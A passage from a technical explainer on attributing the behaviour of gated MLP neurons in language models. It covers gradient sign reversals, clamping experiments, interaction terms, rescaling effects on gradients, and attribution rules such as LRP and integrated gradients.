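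Suppose L is the logit of "again", and consider only the direct path from the neuron to that logit. The downstream gradient is negative because the output weight points away from "again". When the gate is open, the gradient with respect to u is also negative. On "once", SiLU(g) is negative, which makes the gradient with respect to u positive. An analyst who looked only at that prompt would conclude that the neuron's value input promotes "again".

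The evidence for this case is fairly thin. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all in the last layers, and they acknowledge that this could look like cherry-picking. They inferred the neuron's role from its weights and its activations on text, without ablating it. The activations in the reinforcing case are also weak. The evidence shows that the reversal happens in a meaningful context, but not how much it changes the prediction.

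### Clamping negative pre-activations

Kong and colleagues tested the role of negative pre-activations by intervening on the Wasserstein neurons described earlier. To find these neurons, they ran WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through each model and recorded every neuron's pre-activations (the gate inputs, in gated models). They rescaled each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match that distribution. The main tests used the 1% of neurons with the largest distance in each layer of three SwiGLU models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base). Experiments on training and on individual neurons used the Pythia models, which have GELU and no gate.

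The main intervention set a chosen neuron's pre-activation to zero whenever it was negative. In a gated neuron, this makes the output zero whatever the value input is. One control applied the same clamp to an equal number of random neurons. Another applied it to the neurons with the *smallest* Wasserstein distance, adding more of them until perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose as much as in the main test. This required clamping about 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

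Clamping the 2% of neurons with the largest distance was enough to double perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while doubling it in Qwen took clamping 5%. Kong and colleagues also tested the models' grammar with two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE, which pair a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered ungrammatical one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%.

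| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | 1% Wasserstein neurons | 1% random neurons | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

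On TSE, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance. It fell much less on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar. In Llama, the early layers mattered most. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error by 20% on words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

Kong and colleagues argue that the damage is specific to syntax, because the matched control did more harm on eight benchmarks of reasoning and comprehension. The Wasserstein clamp lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, and the matched control lowered it by about 11. For Mistral, the drops were 1 and 8 points. In Qwen, however, the Wasserstein clamp lowered the average slightly more than the control did, by 2.0 points against 1.7. The specificity is therefore clear in only two of the three models, although the negative side of these neurons clearly affects the output in all three.

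Further variants changed other parts of the activation function:

- Replacing SiLU with ReLU on the positive side only, so that positive pre-activations passed through unchanged, made very little difference.
- Setting positive pre-activations to zero did more damage than setting negative ones to zero.
- Flipping the sign of the negative post-activations, for 2% of neurons, raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. This was worse than removing the positive side.

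Kong and colleagues conclude from the last result that the sign of the negative outputs carries essential information, since the flip preserves their size. But flipping a SiLU output of −0.2 to 0.2 moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so a first-order estimate of the change in loss is also twice as large. The flip raised the loss by about 5.9 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), whereas the 2% clamp in Llama and Mistral doubled perplexity, an increase of only 0.7 nats. Extrapolating from small changes in these outputs would badly underestimate the effect of reversing them.

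Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B suggests how a model can use the dip. Kong and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar their input vectors were. One of these pairs was "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, one more so than the other. ReLU would map both to zero, but GELU maps the more negative value almost to zero and leaves the other clearly negative, so the neuron's outputs for the two tokens still differ.

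Pairs of similar inputs that both gave a neuron negative values were common in every layer of Pythia 1.4B. They were less common in Llama, where neurons mostly gave one input a positive value and the other a negative one. Llama's early layers had more of the negative pairs, and clamping negative values to zero also harmed those layers most. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because the clamp completely erases the difference between two negative values and so is bound to affect those pairs most.

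### Evidence beyond the selected neurons

Before these results, researchers often treated GELU as a smoothed ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze quote Gurnee and colleagues, who called it "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" but also invited case studies of mechanisms that use its negative values. The ReLU view holds fairly well for a small set of ordinary neurons, since clamping a random 1% changed no grammar score in the table by more than 0.3 points. It fails for the Wasserstein neurons and for ordinary neurons in large numbers. The perplexity-matched control clamped only negative pre-activations, and it substantially reduced the models' general ability.

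Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, studied whole layers in ten gated models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. They call a gate closed when its input is zero or negative, and found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a given token. Setting the output of every closed gate to zero, without retraining, left the models with losses of 3.9 to 13.3 nats per token, too high for a working language model. An output of zero is therefore far from neutral when applied to all closed gates together. Removing a matched amount of open-gate output also broke the models, so the result doesn't show that closed gates matter more than open ones.

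Models can partly adapt to losing the negative side. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the closed gates' output to zero. The final loss was 2.89, compared with 2.72 for a copy that kept normal SiLU, and the gap was still narrowing. In models of 51 million parameters trained from scratch, removing the negative side made no detectable difference (a loss of 3.439 versus 3.441). Ge and colleagues found the same pattern for the positive tail of the gate.

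The same paper also finds a combined effect of closed gates that matters for gradients. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons have an output weight that points at least slightly in the direction of their value weight. Such a neuron strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a small fraction of it when its gate is closed. Since most gates are closed, the subtractions add up. On average over directions, the next gated MLP layer subtracts 15% to 46% of whatever direction it receives, and closed gates account for most or all of this. The effect varies widely across directions, and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

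A gradient that passes back through the layer contains the same negative terms. When an attribution shows a later layer suppressing a feature, part of the suppression may therefore be a general effect of closed gates rather than specific to that feature. Patrawala and colleagues had earlier interpreted the opposition between adjacent layers as selective rejection of wrong features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP layer opposes the previous layer's output at the same token slightly less than it opposes that layer's output at another token, which counts against selective rejection. They propose correcting for the contraction when tracing features, but haven't tested this.

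The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, which was measured separately, did not oppose the previous layer's output in this way. Models without gates did oppose it, but through a different mechanism. The gradient through a plain GELU neuron depends on the function's slope, which is never more than slightly negative. In Pythia-160m and two GPT-2 models, the opposition came instead from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

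The percentage of closed gates also indicates how common each kind of sign reversal can be. When a closed gate's input is below zero, the gradient with respect to the value input has the opposite sign from when the gate is open. This happens in most neurons at most tokens, though many of these gradients will be tiny. The gradient with respect to the gate input reverses only when the gate input is below −1.28 for SwiGLU or −0.75 for GeGLU, so the 62% to 83% of gates that are closed is an upper limit for that reversal.

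## Why a gradient cannot show that a gated neuron needs two conditions

For a neuron without a gate, the errors come from the shape of the activation function, and averaging its slope between the two states removes them. A gated neuron also multiplies the activation function's output by the value input. The effect of changing either factor depends on the size of the other, and a gradient reflects only the other's size on the current prompt.

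### Each input's gradient depends on the other input

With a downstream gradient of 1, the earlier formulas for the two gradients of a SwiGLU neuron reduce to

∂h/∂u = SiLU(g)

∂h/∂g = u·SiLU′(g)

The gradient for the value input doesn't contain u at all. It is simply the gate's current output. The gradient for the gate input is the slope of SiLU multiplied by u, so it is zero whenever u is zero. In the four states of the example neuron, the gradients are:

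| State | g | u | Output h | ∂h/∂g | ∂h/∂u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Value only | −3 | 3 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Gate only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Both high | 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 3.27 | 1.76 |

When both inputs are low (g = −3, u = 0), the gradient is exactly zero for the gate g and slightly negative for the value u. You can't tell from these gradients that the neuron outputs 5.28 when both inputs rise. Both gradients are correct, because changing g alone by any amount has no effect while u is 0, and raising u alone lowers the output slightly while g is −3.

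The same dependence affects any attempt to trace the neuron's output back to earlier parts of the model. The gradient of h with respect to the residual stream vector x (after normalisation) is

∂h/∂x = SiLU(g)·w_value + u·SiLU′(g)·w_gate

The gradient mixes the neuron's two input directions in proportions that change from prompt to prompt. Suppose one attention head writes the "review" signal, which raises u from 0 to 3, and another writes the signal that a verb is coming, which raises g from −3 to 2. If each head's attribution is the gradient times its contribution, then on a prompt with both signals the first head's attribution is 5.28 and the second's is 16.36. On a prompt with only the "review" signal, the first head's attribution is −0.43. On a prompt with only the verb signal, the second head's attribution is exactly zero, so an attribution graph would show no link between that head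 and the neuron.

### The term that a first-order score leaves out

Let S stand for SiLU(g). If S changes by ΔS and u changes by Δu, the change in the output is

(S + ΔS)(u + Δu) − S·u = S·Δu + u·ΔS + ΔS·Δu

This is exact for changes of any size. S·Δu is the effect of changing the value alone, and u·ΔS is the effect of changing the gate alone. The interaction term, ΔS·Δu, is zero unless both change.

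A first-order score for the two inputs together is

S·Δu + u·SiLU′(g)·Δg

The gradient estimate differs from the exact expansion in two ways. It replaces ΔS with a straight-line approximation, which causes the same curvature error as in an ungated neuron, and it omits the ΔS·Δu term. Correcting the curvature error doesn't restore that term.

The omission hardly matters for small relative changes. If S and u each grow by 10%, their product grows by 21%, and the first two terms account for 20 of those 21 percentage points. If both double, the product grows by 300%, and the first two terms account for 200 of the 300 points. If S and u both start near zero and grow much larger, the first two terms account for almost none of the change.

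In the example neuron, four moves change both inputs at once:

| Move | S·Δu | u·ΔS | ΔS·Δu | True change | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low to both high | −0.43 | 0 | 5.71 | 5.28 | −0.43 |
| Both high to both low | −5.28 | −5.71 | 5.71 | −5.28 | −21.6 |
| Value only to gate only | 0.43 | 5.71 | −5.71 | 0.43 | −0.89 |
| Gate only to value only | 5.28 | 0 | −5.71 | −0.43 | 5.28 |

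Three of the four forecasts have the wrong sign. When both inputs go from low to high, the interaction term is larger than the true change, and the forecast includes only the value input's small negative effect.

The forecast for switching both inputs off has the right sign but is about four times too large. Curvature causes part of this error. Using the true change in SiLU instead of its slope at 2 gives a forecast of −11.0, which is still about twice the true drop. The remaining error arises because removing either input is enough to remove the whole output, so adding the two effects counts that loss twice. The interaction term of +5.71 corrects for the double counting.

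A second derivative at the same point would not help. The mixed derivative ∂²h/∂g∂u, which describes how the two inputs combine, equals SiLU′(g), or −0.088 at g = −3. For a joint change of 5 in g and 3 in u, this gives an estimated interaction of −1.32, while the true value is 5.71. The interaction depends on the gate passing its threshold, which the derivatives at g = −3 don't reflect. Measuring the interaction requires the gate's output at both g = −3 and g = 2.

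### Gradient times input counts the output twice

Gradient times input describes only one state, and even for that state its scores can fail completeness, meaning they don't sum to the neuron's output. When both inputs of the example neuron are high, the gate input scores 2 × 3.27 = 6.54 and the value input scores 3 × 1.76 = 5.28. The sum is 11.8, more than twice the output of 5.28.

A short calculation gives the size of the excess for any state of a SwiGLU neuron:

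g·∂h/∂g + u·∂h/∂u = h·(2 + g·(1 − σ(g)))

In a plain product g·u, each factor's gradient times input equals the whole product, so the sum is always twice the output. SiLU's curvature shifts this multiplier away from 2. The multiplier peaks at about 2.28 near g = 1.28, then falls back toward 2 as the gate opens wider.

The result is less predictable when the gate is closed. At g = −3 and u = 3, the gate's score is 0.79 and the value's score is −0.43. They sum to 0.37, but the output is −0.43.

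Some attribution rules halve the credit at the multiplication to avoid counting it twice. This restores the total but can't show whether the neuron needed both inputs.

### An AND-like neuron and an additive one

An analyst who sees gradients of 3.27 and 1.76 in the state with both inputs high might conclude that the neuron adds up two separate pieces of evidence. An additive neuron could indeed produce these numbers. Consider

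h_add = 3·SiLU(g) + 1.76·u − 5.28

There is no multiplication of g by u here, so the effect of one input never depends on the other. At g = 2 and u = 3, this neuron has the same output as the gated one and the same two gradients. Elsewhere, the outputs are:

| g | u | Gated neuron | Additive neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −5.71 |

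The two neurons also respond identically when an analyst patches only one input from the starting state, whether the gate is set to any value with u held at 3 or the value input is set to any value with g held at 2. Their outputs differ only when both inputs change, and the gap of 5.71 in that case is the interaction term again.

The limitation also applies to exact activation patching when it changes one input at a time from a single prompt. When both inputs are high, removing either one shows that it is *necessary* for the large output, given the other, but this is true of both the gated neuron and the additive neuron. Removing both inputs distinguishes the neurons, because the gated neuron's output stays at about zero after the second removal, while the additive neuron's output falls far below zero.

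Starting with both inputs low leads to a different mistake. There, the gated neuron has the same gradients as a neuron that outputs −0.14·u and ignores the gate, and changing one input at a time again doesn't distinguish the two. An analyst would probably dismiss the gated neuron as almost inactive, since raising either input alone produces at most a small negative output.

Calling the neuron "AND-like" is still a simplification. A logical AND outputs either true or false, while this neuron's output grows with each input once the other is positive. A negative value input also produces a large negative output when the gate is open, which has no equivalent in logic.

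### When one feature drives both inputs

The gate and value weights may also pick up the same feature. If g = u = x, the output is x·SiLU(x), or x²·σ(x), and its slope at x = 0 is zero. In any gated neuron, the gradients with respect to g and u are both zero when g and u are both zero. An ungated SiLU or GELU neuron has a slope of one half at zero.

Two such neurons can compute an exact square. Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, prove that

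SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = x²

where SwiGLU(x) means that the gate and value inputs both equal x. The proof takes one line, because σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to 1:

x²·σ(x) + x²·σ(−x) = x²

One neuron reads x through both sets of weights, the other reads −x through both, and the two write to the same direction. Their combined output is x², so the gradient is 2x. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so a first-order estimate predicts that changing x has no effect, but raising x to 3 raises the output to 9. At x = 3, gradient times input gives 18, twice the true output.

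Ellmen and colleagues were interested in squares because the squared distance between two points in space is a sum of squares. They suggest that gated layers could help a transformer work with protein coordinates. The lemma proves what a gated layer can compute, but it is not evidence that trained models do this, and the protein model in the same paper used GELU without gates.

The identity f(z) − f(−z) = z, which SiLU and GELU both satisfy, extends the construction to two different features:

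SiLU(g)·u + SiLU(−g)·(−u) = g·u

Two SwiGLU or GeGLU neurons can together multiply any two signals, g and u, exactly. In the product g·u, the gradient for g is u and the gradient for u is g. If one signal is zero on a prompt, the other gets no credit there, and if both are zero, neither does.

### Signs and scales of the value input

When the gate is open, h has the same sign as u. If another prompt sets the example neuron's value input to −3 with the gate still at 2, the output is −5.28 and the gate's gradient changes from 3.27 to −3.27. Opening the gate further raises the output on the first prompt and lowers it on the second. The average gate gradient over the two prompts is therefore zero, even though the gate matters equally on both. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

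The sign of u is itself partly a convention. Multiply the value weights w_value by any non-zero number c and divide the output weights w_out by c. The value input becomes c·u and the output becomes c·h, but the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, h·w_out, stays the same. The sign flip mentioned earlier is the case c = −1. For the example neuron with both inputs high, and with a downstream gradient of 1 before the change:

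| Quantity | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value input u | 3 | 30 | −3 |
| Output h | 5.28 | 52.8 | −5.28 |
| ∂L/∂h | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| ∂L/∂u | 1.76 | 0.176 | −1.76 |
| u·∂L/∂u | 5.28 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| ∂L/∂g | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.27 |

The raw gradient for the value input u can take any size and either sign without any change in what the model computes. The raw gradients of 3.27 for the gate g and 1.76 for u therefore don't show that the gate matters more. With c = 0.1, the value's gradient would be 17.6, while the gate's would still be 3.27. Multiplying the value's gradient by the activation, or by a change in activation as attribution patching does, cancels c.

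Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied this kind of rescaling for gradients with respect to a model's weights. If each component has a pair of weight matrices that can be rescaled this way, and none of their gradients is zero, the scales can be chosen to produce any ranking of the components by raw gradient size. The result covers the value and output weights of SwiGLU neurons.

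Kim's pruning experiments concern attention heads, whose weights can be rescaled in a similar way. In one case, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but ranking their heads by raw gradient led to different choices for four of the 22 heads removed. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Some compression tools routinely rescale weights in just this way, so the problem can arise without anyone trying to fool the method.

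The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, number 9634 in layer 31, illustrates the sign convention. Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper gives its extreme activations as 5.12 and −3.48, while the documentation for their later tool, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), gives them as −5.12 and 3.48. The neuron is the same, but the later work flips the signs of both its value and output weights so that its value weight points roughly the same way as its gate weight.

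### Gate and value directions in trained models

The example neuron needs two conditions by construction. For real neurons, the weights offer some evidence of whether two conditions are needed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each pair of the three weight vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles.

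They sorted neurons into six classes according to whether the output weight resembles the value weight, the gate weight, both or neither. The cut-off is a cosine of about 0.5. They call the line between conditional and unconditional classes somewhat arbitrary. The last column of the table below gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, with atypical variants counted in their main class.

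| Class | Output weight compared with value weight | Output weight compared with gate weight | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Weakly related | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Weakly related | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Weakly related | Similar or opposite | 6.8% |
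| Orthogonal output | Weakly related | Weakly related | 54.6% |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the direction that its value weight reads when its gate is open. The gate reads a different direction, which serves as the condition. A conditional depletion neuron weakens the value direction under a similar condition. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate reads, by an amount that depends on the value input.

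In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write to a direction they read, so they fall outside the orthogonal output class. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. In OLMo-7B, the corresponding figures are 45% and 77%. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Towards the last layers, neurons increasingly weaken the direction they read.

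Gerstner and Schütze also found that the gate and value weights of most neurons are nearly at right angles, so most neurons respond to two different directions in the residual stream. This fits the idea of two conditions, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random vectors are also nearly at right angles. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. If training had not coordinated a neuron's gate and value weights at all, they would still be nearly at right angles.

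The gate and value weights can point in different directions and still detect the same concept, a pattern Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking". For example, if the gate weights are (1, 0) and the value weights are (0, 1), they are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A concept along (1, 1) therefore raises both the gate and value inputs.

Needing two conditions makes the neuron more precise. If both sets of weights were (1, 0), the neuron could activate strongly anywhere in half of the plane. With (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the value, strong positive outputs occur only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive, so a vector that overlaps with only one of the two directions doesn't activate the neuron strongly.

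In neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, for example, the gate and value weights are nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.03), yet both respond to contexts where an expression of place, such as "here" or "therein", is likely. The neuron promotes "there", and its largest activation in the sample is on the phrase "here or", just before "there". Neuron 9766 in layer 28 behaves similarly for "well", with its strongest activation on "Oh" just before ", well", although its two input directions overlap more (cosine 0.48).

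In double checking, g and u both respond to the same concept. Gradient times input credits that concept once through each input, so its total is about twice the neuron's output when the gate is wide open. The two scores also look much like those of a neuron that requires two unrelated concepts. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would have to check whether g and u ever vary separately in real text.

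All of this evidence comes from weights and a few hand-picked neurons. Gerstner and Schütze leave ablating the conditional enrichment neurons to future work, so their claim that these neurons enrich the model's representation of a concept is still a hypothesis.

### What activations add to the weights

Gerstner and Schütze address part of this gap with GLUScope. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and counted how often each combination of signs of g and u occurred in each neuron. They also kept the 16 most extreme examples of each combination. A conventional tool that lists only the largest activations would mix these combinations or miss some of them.

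Guessing the signs of g and u from a neuron's weights can give a very wrong answer. After the sign flip, neuron 9634's gate and value weights have a cosine of 0.72. If the residual stream had no preferred direction, g and u would share a sign on about three quarters of tokens. But the gate was positive and the value negative on 67.7% of tokens. The neuron's inputs evidently have typical values that the angle between its weights doesn't reveal.

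The case that Gerstner and Schütze could interpret best, in which the neuron reinforces "again", was less common. It requires both inputs to be negative, which happened on 17.3% of tokens, and the output in this case never exceeded 1.58. The neuron's other activations reach 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its strongest activations would have left this behaviour out.

In GLUScope's data, the cosine of a neuron's value and output weights has a strong negative correlation with how often its gate is positive. Neurons that would strengthen what they read tend to have gates that are seldom positive, while the gates of neurons that would weaken it are positive more often.

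This pattern may explain why gradients and weights can lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of model. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared each neuron's output weight with the gradient of its output, averaged over a set of inputs, rather than with its input weights. For GELU neurons without gates, the average slope is almost always positive, so in the models they trained the weights alone give the sign of the relation. For gated neurons, the gradient includes the value direction multiplied by SiLU(g). If the gate is usually closed, the average of SiLU(g) can be negative, which reverses the sign of the value direction's contribution. Oh and colleagues warn that gradients and weights can disagree about a gated neuron for this reason.

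Their results for OLMo-1B, a smaller SwiGLU model, look like such a disagreement. In each layer, they picked the 16 neurons whose average gradient and output weight were most strongly related. These neurons wrote against the direction of their gradient in most layers, and mostly along it only in the last layer. The weights in Gerstner and Schütze's 12 models suggest roughly the reverse, with strengthening in the early-middle layers and weakening at the end.

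The small subtractions that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured when gates are closed could explain much of the difference. A strengthening neuron whose gate seldom opens subtracts from its value direction on most tokens, so averaged over many tokens it would appear to oppose what it reads, as a weakening neuron does. The comparison is loose because it sets 16 selected neurons per layer against the typical neuron, and because the average gradient also includes the gate's own direction. A direct test would compute both measures for the same neurons and split the gradient by the sign of the gate.

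## Rules that divide credit between the gate and the value

When both inputs of the example neuron are high, gradient times input assigns 6.54 to the gate and 5.28 to the value, although the neuron's output is 5.28. Several attribution methods correct this by changing how the gradient passes backwards through the neuron, without changing the model's activations or predictions. For these input values, the value's credit ranges from 0.56 to the full 5.28, depending on the method and its baseline.

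### Relevance in place of gradients

Most of these rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that starts with the model's output and distributes it backwards through the layers as "relevance". Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the relevance of an activation a as

relevance of a = a·ρ

The number ρ replaces the gradient ∂L/∂a, and each type of layer has its own rule for computing it. Many of these rules are designed to keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer, which amounts to completeness.

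RelP, short for relevance patching, puts ρ into the attribution patching formula:

estimated effect of n = (n_other − n_clean)·ρ

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. You can implement most of the rules by marking part of a calculation as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it. In a normalisation layer, for example, the constant is the divisor.

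### The identity rule

The identity rule applies to the activation function. It treats σ(g) in SiLU(g) = g·σ(g) as a constant, so the backward pass uses σ(g), the secant slope from zero described earlier, instead of SiLU′(g). At g = 2, the slope is 0.88 instead of 1.09. For GELU, the constant is Φ(g).

In a gated neuron, the rule gives each input a score equal to the whole output:

gate: g·σ(g)·u = h

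value: u·SiLU(g) = h

In the example, both inputs score 5.28. Each score equals the drop in the neuron's output when that input alone is set to zero, because SiLU(0) = 0 and the product is zero either way. The scores sum to 10.57, twice the output, so the identity rule removes the error from curvature but not the double counting.

This secant slope is always positive, so it can have the wrong sign for a small change when the gate is closed. It can also badly underestimate a large change. At g = −3 and u = 3, the rule gives the gate a coefficient of +0.14. If g rises by 5, the predicted change is +0.71, but the true change is +5.71.

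### The half rule

The half rule halves the gradient wherever it passes backwards through a product of two signals. Together with the identity rule, it gives the gate and the value 2.64 each, and these two credits sum to the output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the two rules restore completeness for a whole gated layer. Let s stand for the frozen value of σ(g). The neuron's output is then

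h = s·(w_gate·x)·(w_value·x)

Doubling x doubles both dot products and so multiplies h by four. In general, multiplying x by α multiplies h by α². Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions says that gradient times input for such a function sums to twice its value. One can also check this directly. The gradient is

∂h/∂x = s·[(w_value·x)·w_gate + (w_gate·x)·w_value]

and its dot product with x is 2·s·(w_gate·x)·(w_value·x) = 2h. Halving the gradient leaves exactly h. The down projection is linear, so the result for single neurons carries over to the layer. Normalisation layers with a frozen divisor and attention layers with frozen attention weights are linear too, and for linear functions without bias terms gradient times input is already complete.

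The half rule alone doesn't make the scores sum to the output. With SiLU's true slope, the gate scores 3.27 and the value 2.64, which sum to 5.91. In the state with g = −3 and u = 3, the halved scores sum to +0.18, while the output is −0.43.

Without the half rule, each gated layer doubles a path's count, so a path through three gated layers counts eight times and a path through ten counts 1,024 times. The rule therefore affects comparisons between early and late neurons as well as the split inside one neuron. A score computed at a neuron's post-activation doesn't use that neuron's own split between gate and value, but it still depends on the split in every later gated layer.

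The proof assumes that each score is a gradient times a whole activation, which means a baseline of zero. With a difference between two prompts, as in attribution patching, the total can be wrong again. Take the example neuron's move from both inputs high to both low:

| Method | Gate | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −16.36 | −5.28 | −21.6 |
| Identity and half rules | −6.61 | −2.64 | −9.2 |
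| True joint change | | | −5.28 |

The rules remove most of the error, but they barely help in the opposite direction. Starting with both inputs low, they predict a change of −0.21, while the true change is +5.28. Halving the gate's coefficient has no effect here because it contains the current u, which is zero.

### Where the half rule came from

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit the half rule to two earlier projects on sequence models that also multiply signals by gates. The 2019 work of Arras and colleagues explains LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and MambaLRP (2024) adapts relevance propagation to Mamba.

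AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) has a more general version, the uniform rule, which divides the gradient by N when an operation multiplies N variables together. According to *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025), Achtibat and colleagues justify the rule with Taylor decomposition and Shapley values.

An input's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the change it causes when inputs are switched on one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. If both factors of a product start at zero, switching on one factor changes nothing, and then switching on the other produces the entire output. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

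RelP then brought the half rule into attribution patching. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and also call it RelP. They were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the connections between them.

### Freezing the gate or scoring only the value

A simpler way to avoid double counting is to treat all of SiLU(g) as a constant. The neuron is then linear in u, so no halving is needed. The value input gets all 5.28 of the credit, and the gate none.

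These scores are complete, but they trace the output back only along the value weights. In the earlier example with two attention heads, freezing the gate gives a score of 5.28 to the head that writes the "review" signal and zero to the head that writes the verb signal, even though the neuron would output −0.43 without the verb head. The score measures what passed through the gate, given that it was open. Freezing the gate also turns the layer into a fixed matrix for each prompt, but the matrix generally differs between prompts.

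Some searches for "query-relevant neurons", meaning neurons that matter for a particular question, score only the value branch. An analyst can do this with an ordinary backward pass by computing u·∂L/∂u and ignoring the gate's score. Since ∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂h)·SiLU(g),

u·∂L/∂u = h·∂L/∂h

The value-only score therefore equals the neuron's post-activation score and is not evidence that the value input matters more than the gate.

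The two scores differ when the baseline isn't zero. If two prompts both have u = 3 and differ only in the gate, the value-only score is zero because the value input doesn't change. The post-activation score includes the full change of 5.71 in the neuron's output.

### Integrated gradients on one gated neuron

Integrated gradients needs no special rule for products, because its scores always sum to the change in output. The path from the baseline determines the split between the gate and the value.

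With a baseline of g = 0 and u = 0, both inputs grow in proportion. At a fraction α of the way along, the gradient for u is SiLU(αg), so the value's score is

u × (average of SiLU(αg) for α from 0 to 1)

For g = 2, the average is 0.781. The value gets 3 × 0.781 = 2.34, and the gate gets the remaining 2.94. The gate gets more than half because SiLU curves upwards on this stretch. Halfway along the path, SiLU is 0.73, less than half of its final 1.76, so the value's gradient is smaller than it would be if SiLU rose in a straight line.

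If the path starts from the state with both inputs low (g = −3, u = 0), the value gets only 0.56 and the gate gets 4.72. The gate input is negative for the first 60% of this path, and there a higher u lowers the output slightly, so most of the increase in u adds no credit for the value.

The following table collects the scores for the state with both inputs high, where the output is 5.28.

| Method | Gate | Value | Sum | What the scores measure |
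|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 | Local slope, extended to zero |
| Identity rule alone | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 | Loss if that input alone goes to zero |
| Half rule alone | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 | Half of each local estimate |
| Identity and half rules | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 | Equal shares of the output |
| Frozen gate | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 | Content passed by the open gate |
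| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 | Shares as both inputs grow from zero |
| Integrated gradients from both low | 4.72 | 0.56 | 5.28 | Shares of the change between the two states |

Four of these methods are complete, counting the two baselines separately, but each splits the credit between the gate and the value differently. Completeness is therefore useful for checking the total, but it doesn't determine the split.

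### One gradient at the midpoint

For a pure product, integrated gradients doesn't require many steps. Suppose a goes from a₀ to a₁ while b goes from b₀ to b₁. The slope for a is b, which changes at a constant rate along the path, so its average is its value at the midpoint. The same holds for b, and one gradient at the midpoint therefore gives the exact total:

½(b₀ + b₁)(a₁ − a₀) + ½(a₀ + a₁)(b₁ − b₀) = a₁b₁ − a₀b₀

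When the path starts at zero, each term equals half the product. The half rule therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients from zero on a product, without the extra backward passes. The identity rule first turns the gated neuron into such a product by freezing σ(g). Integrated gradients gave 2.34 and 2.94 above, rather than an even split, because σ(g) changes along the path and the method credits that change to the gate.

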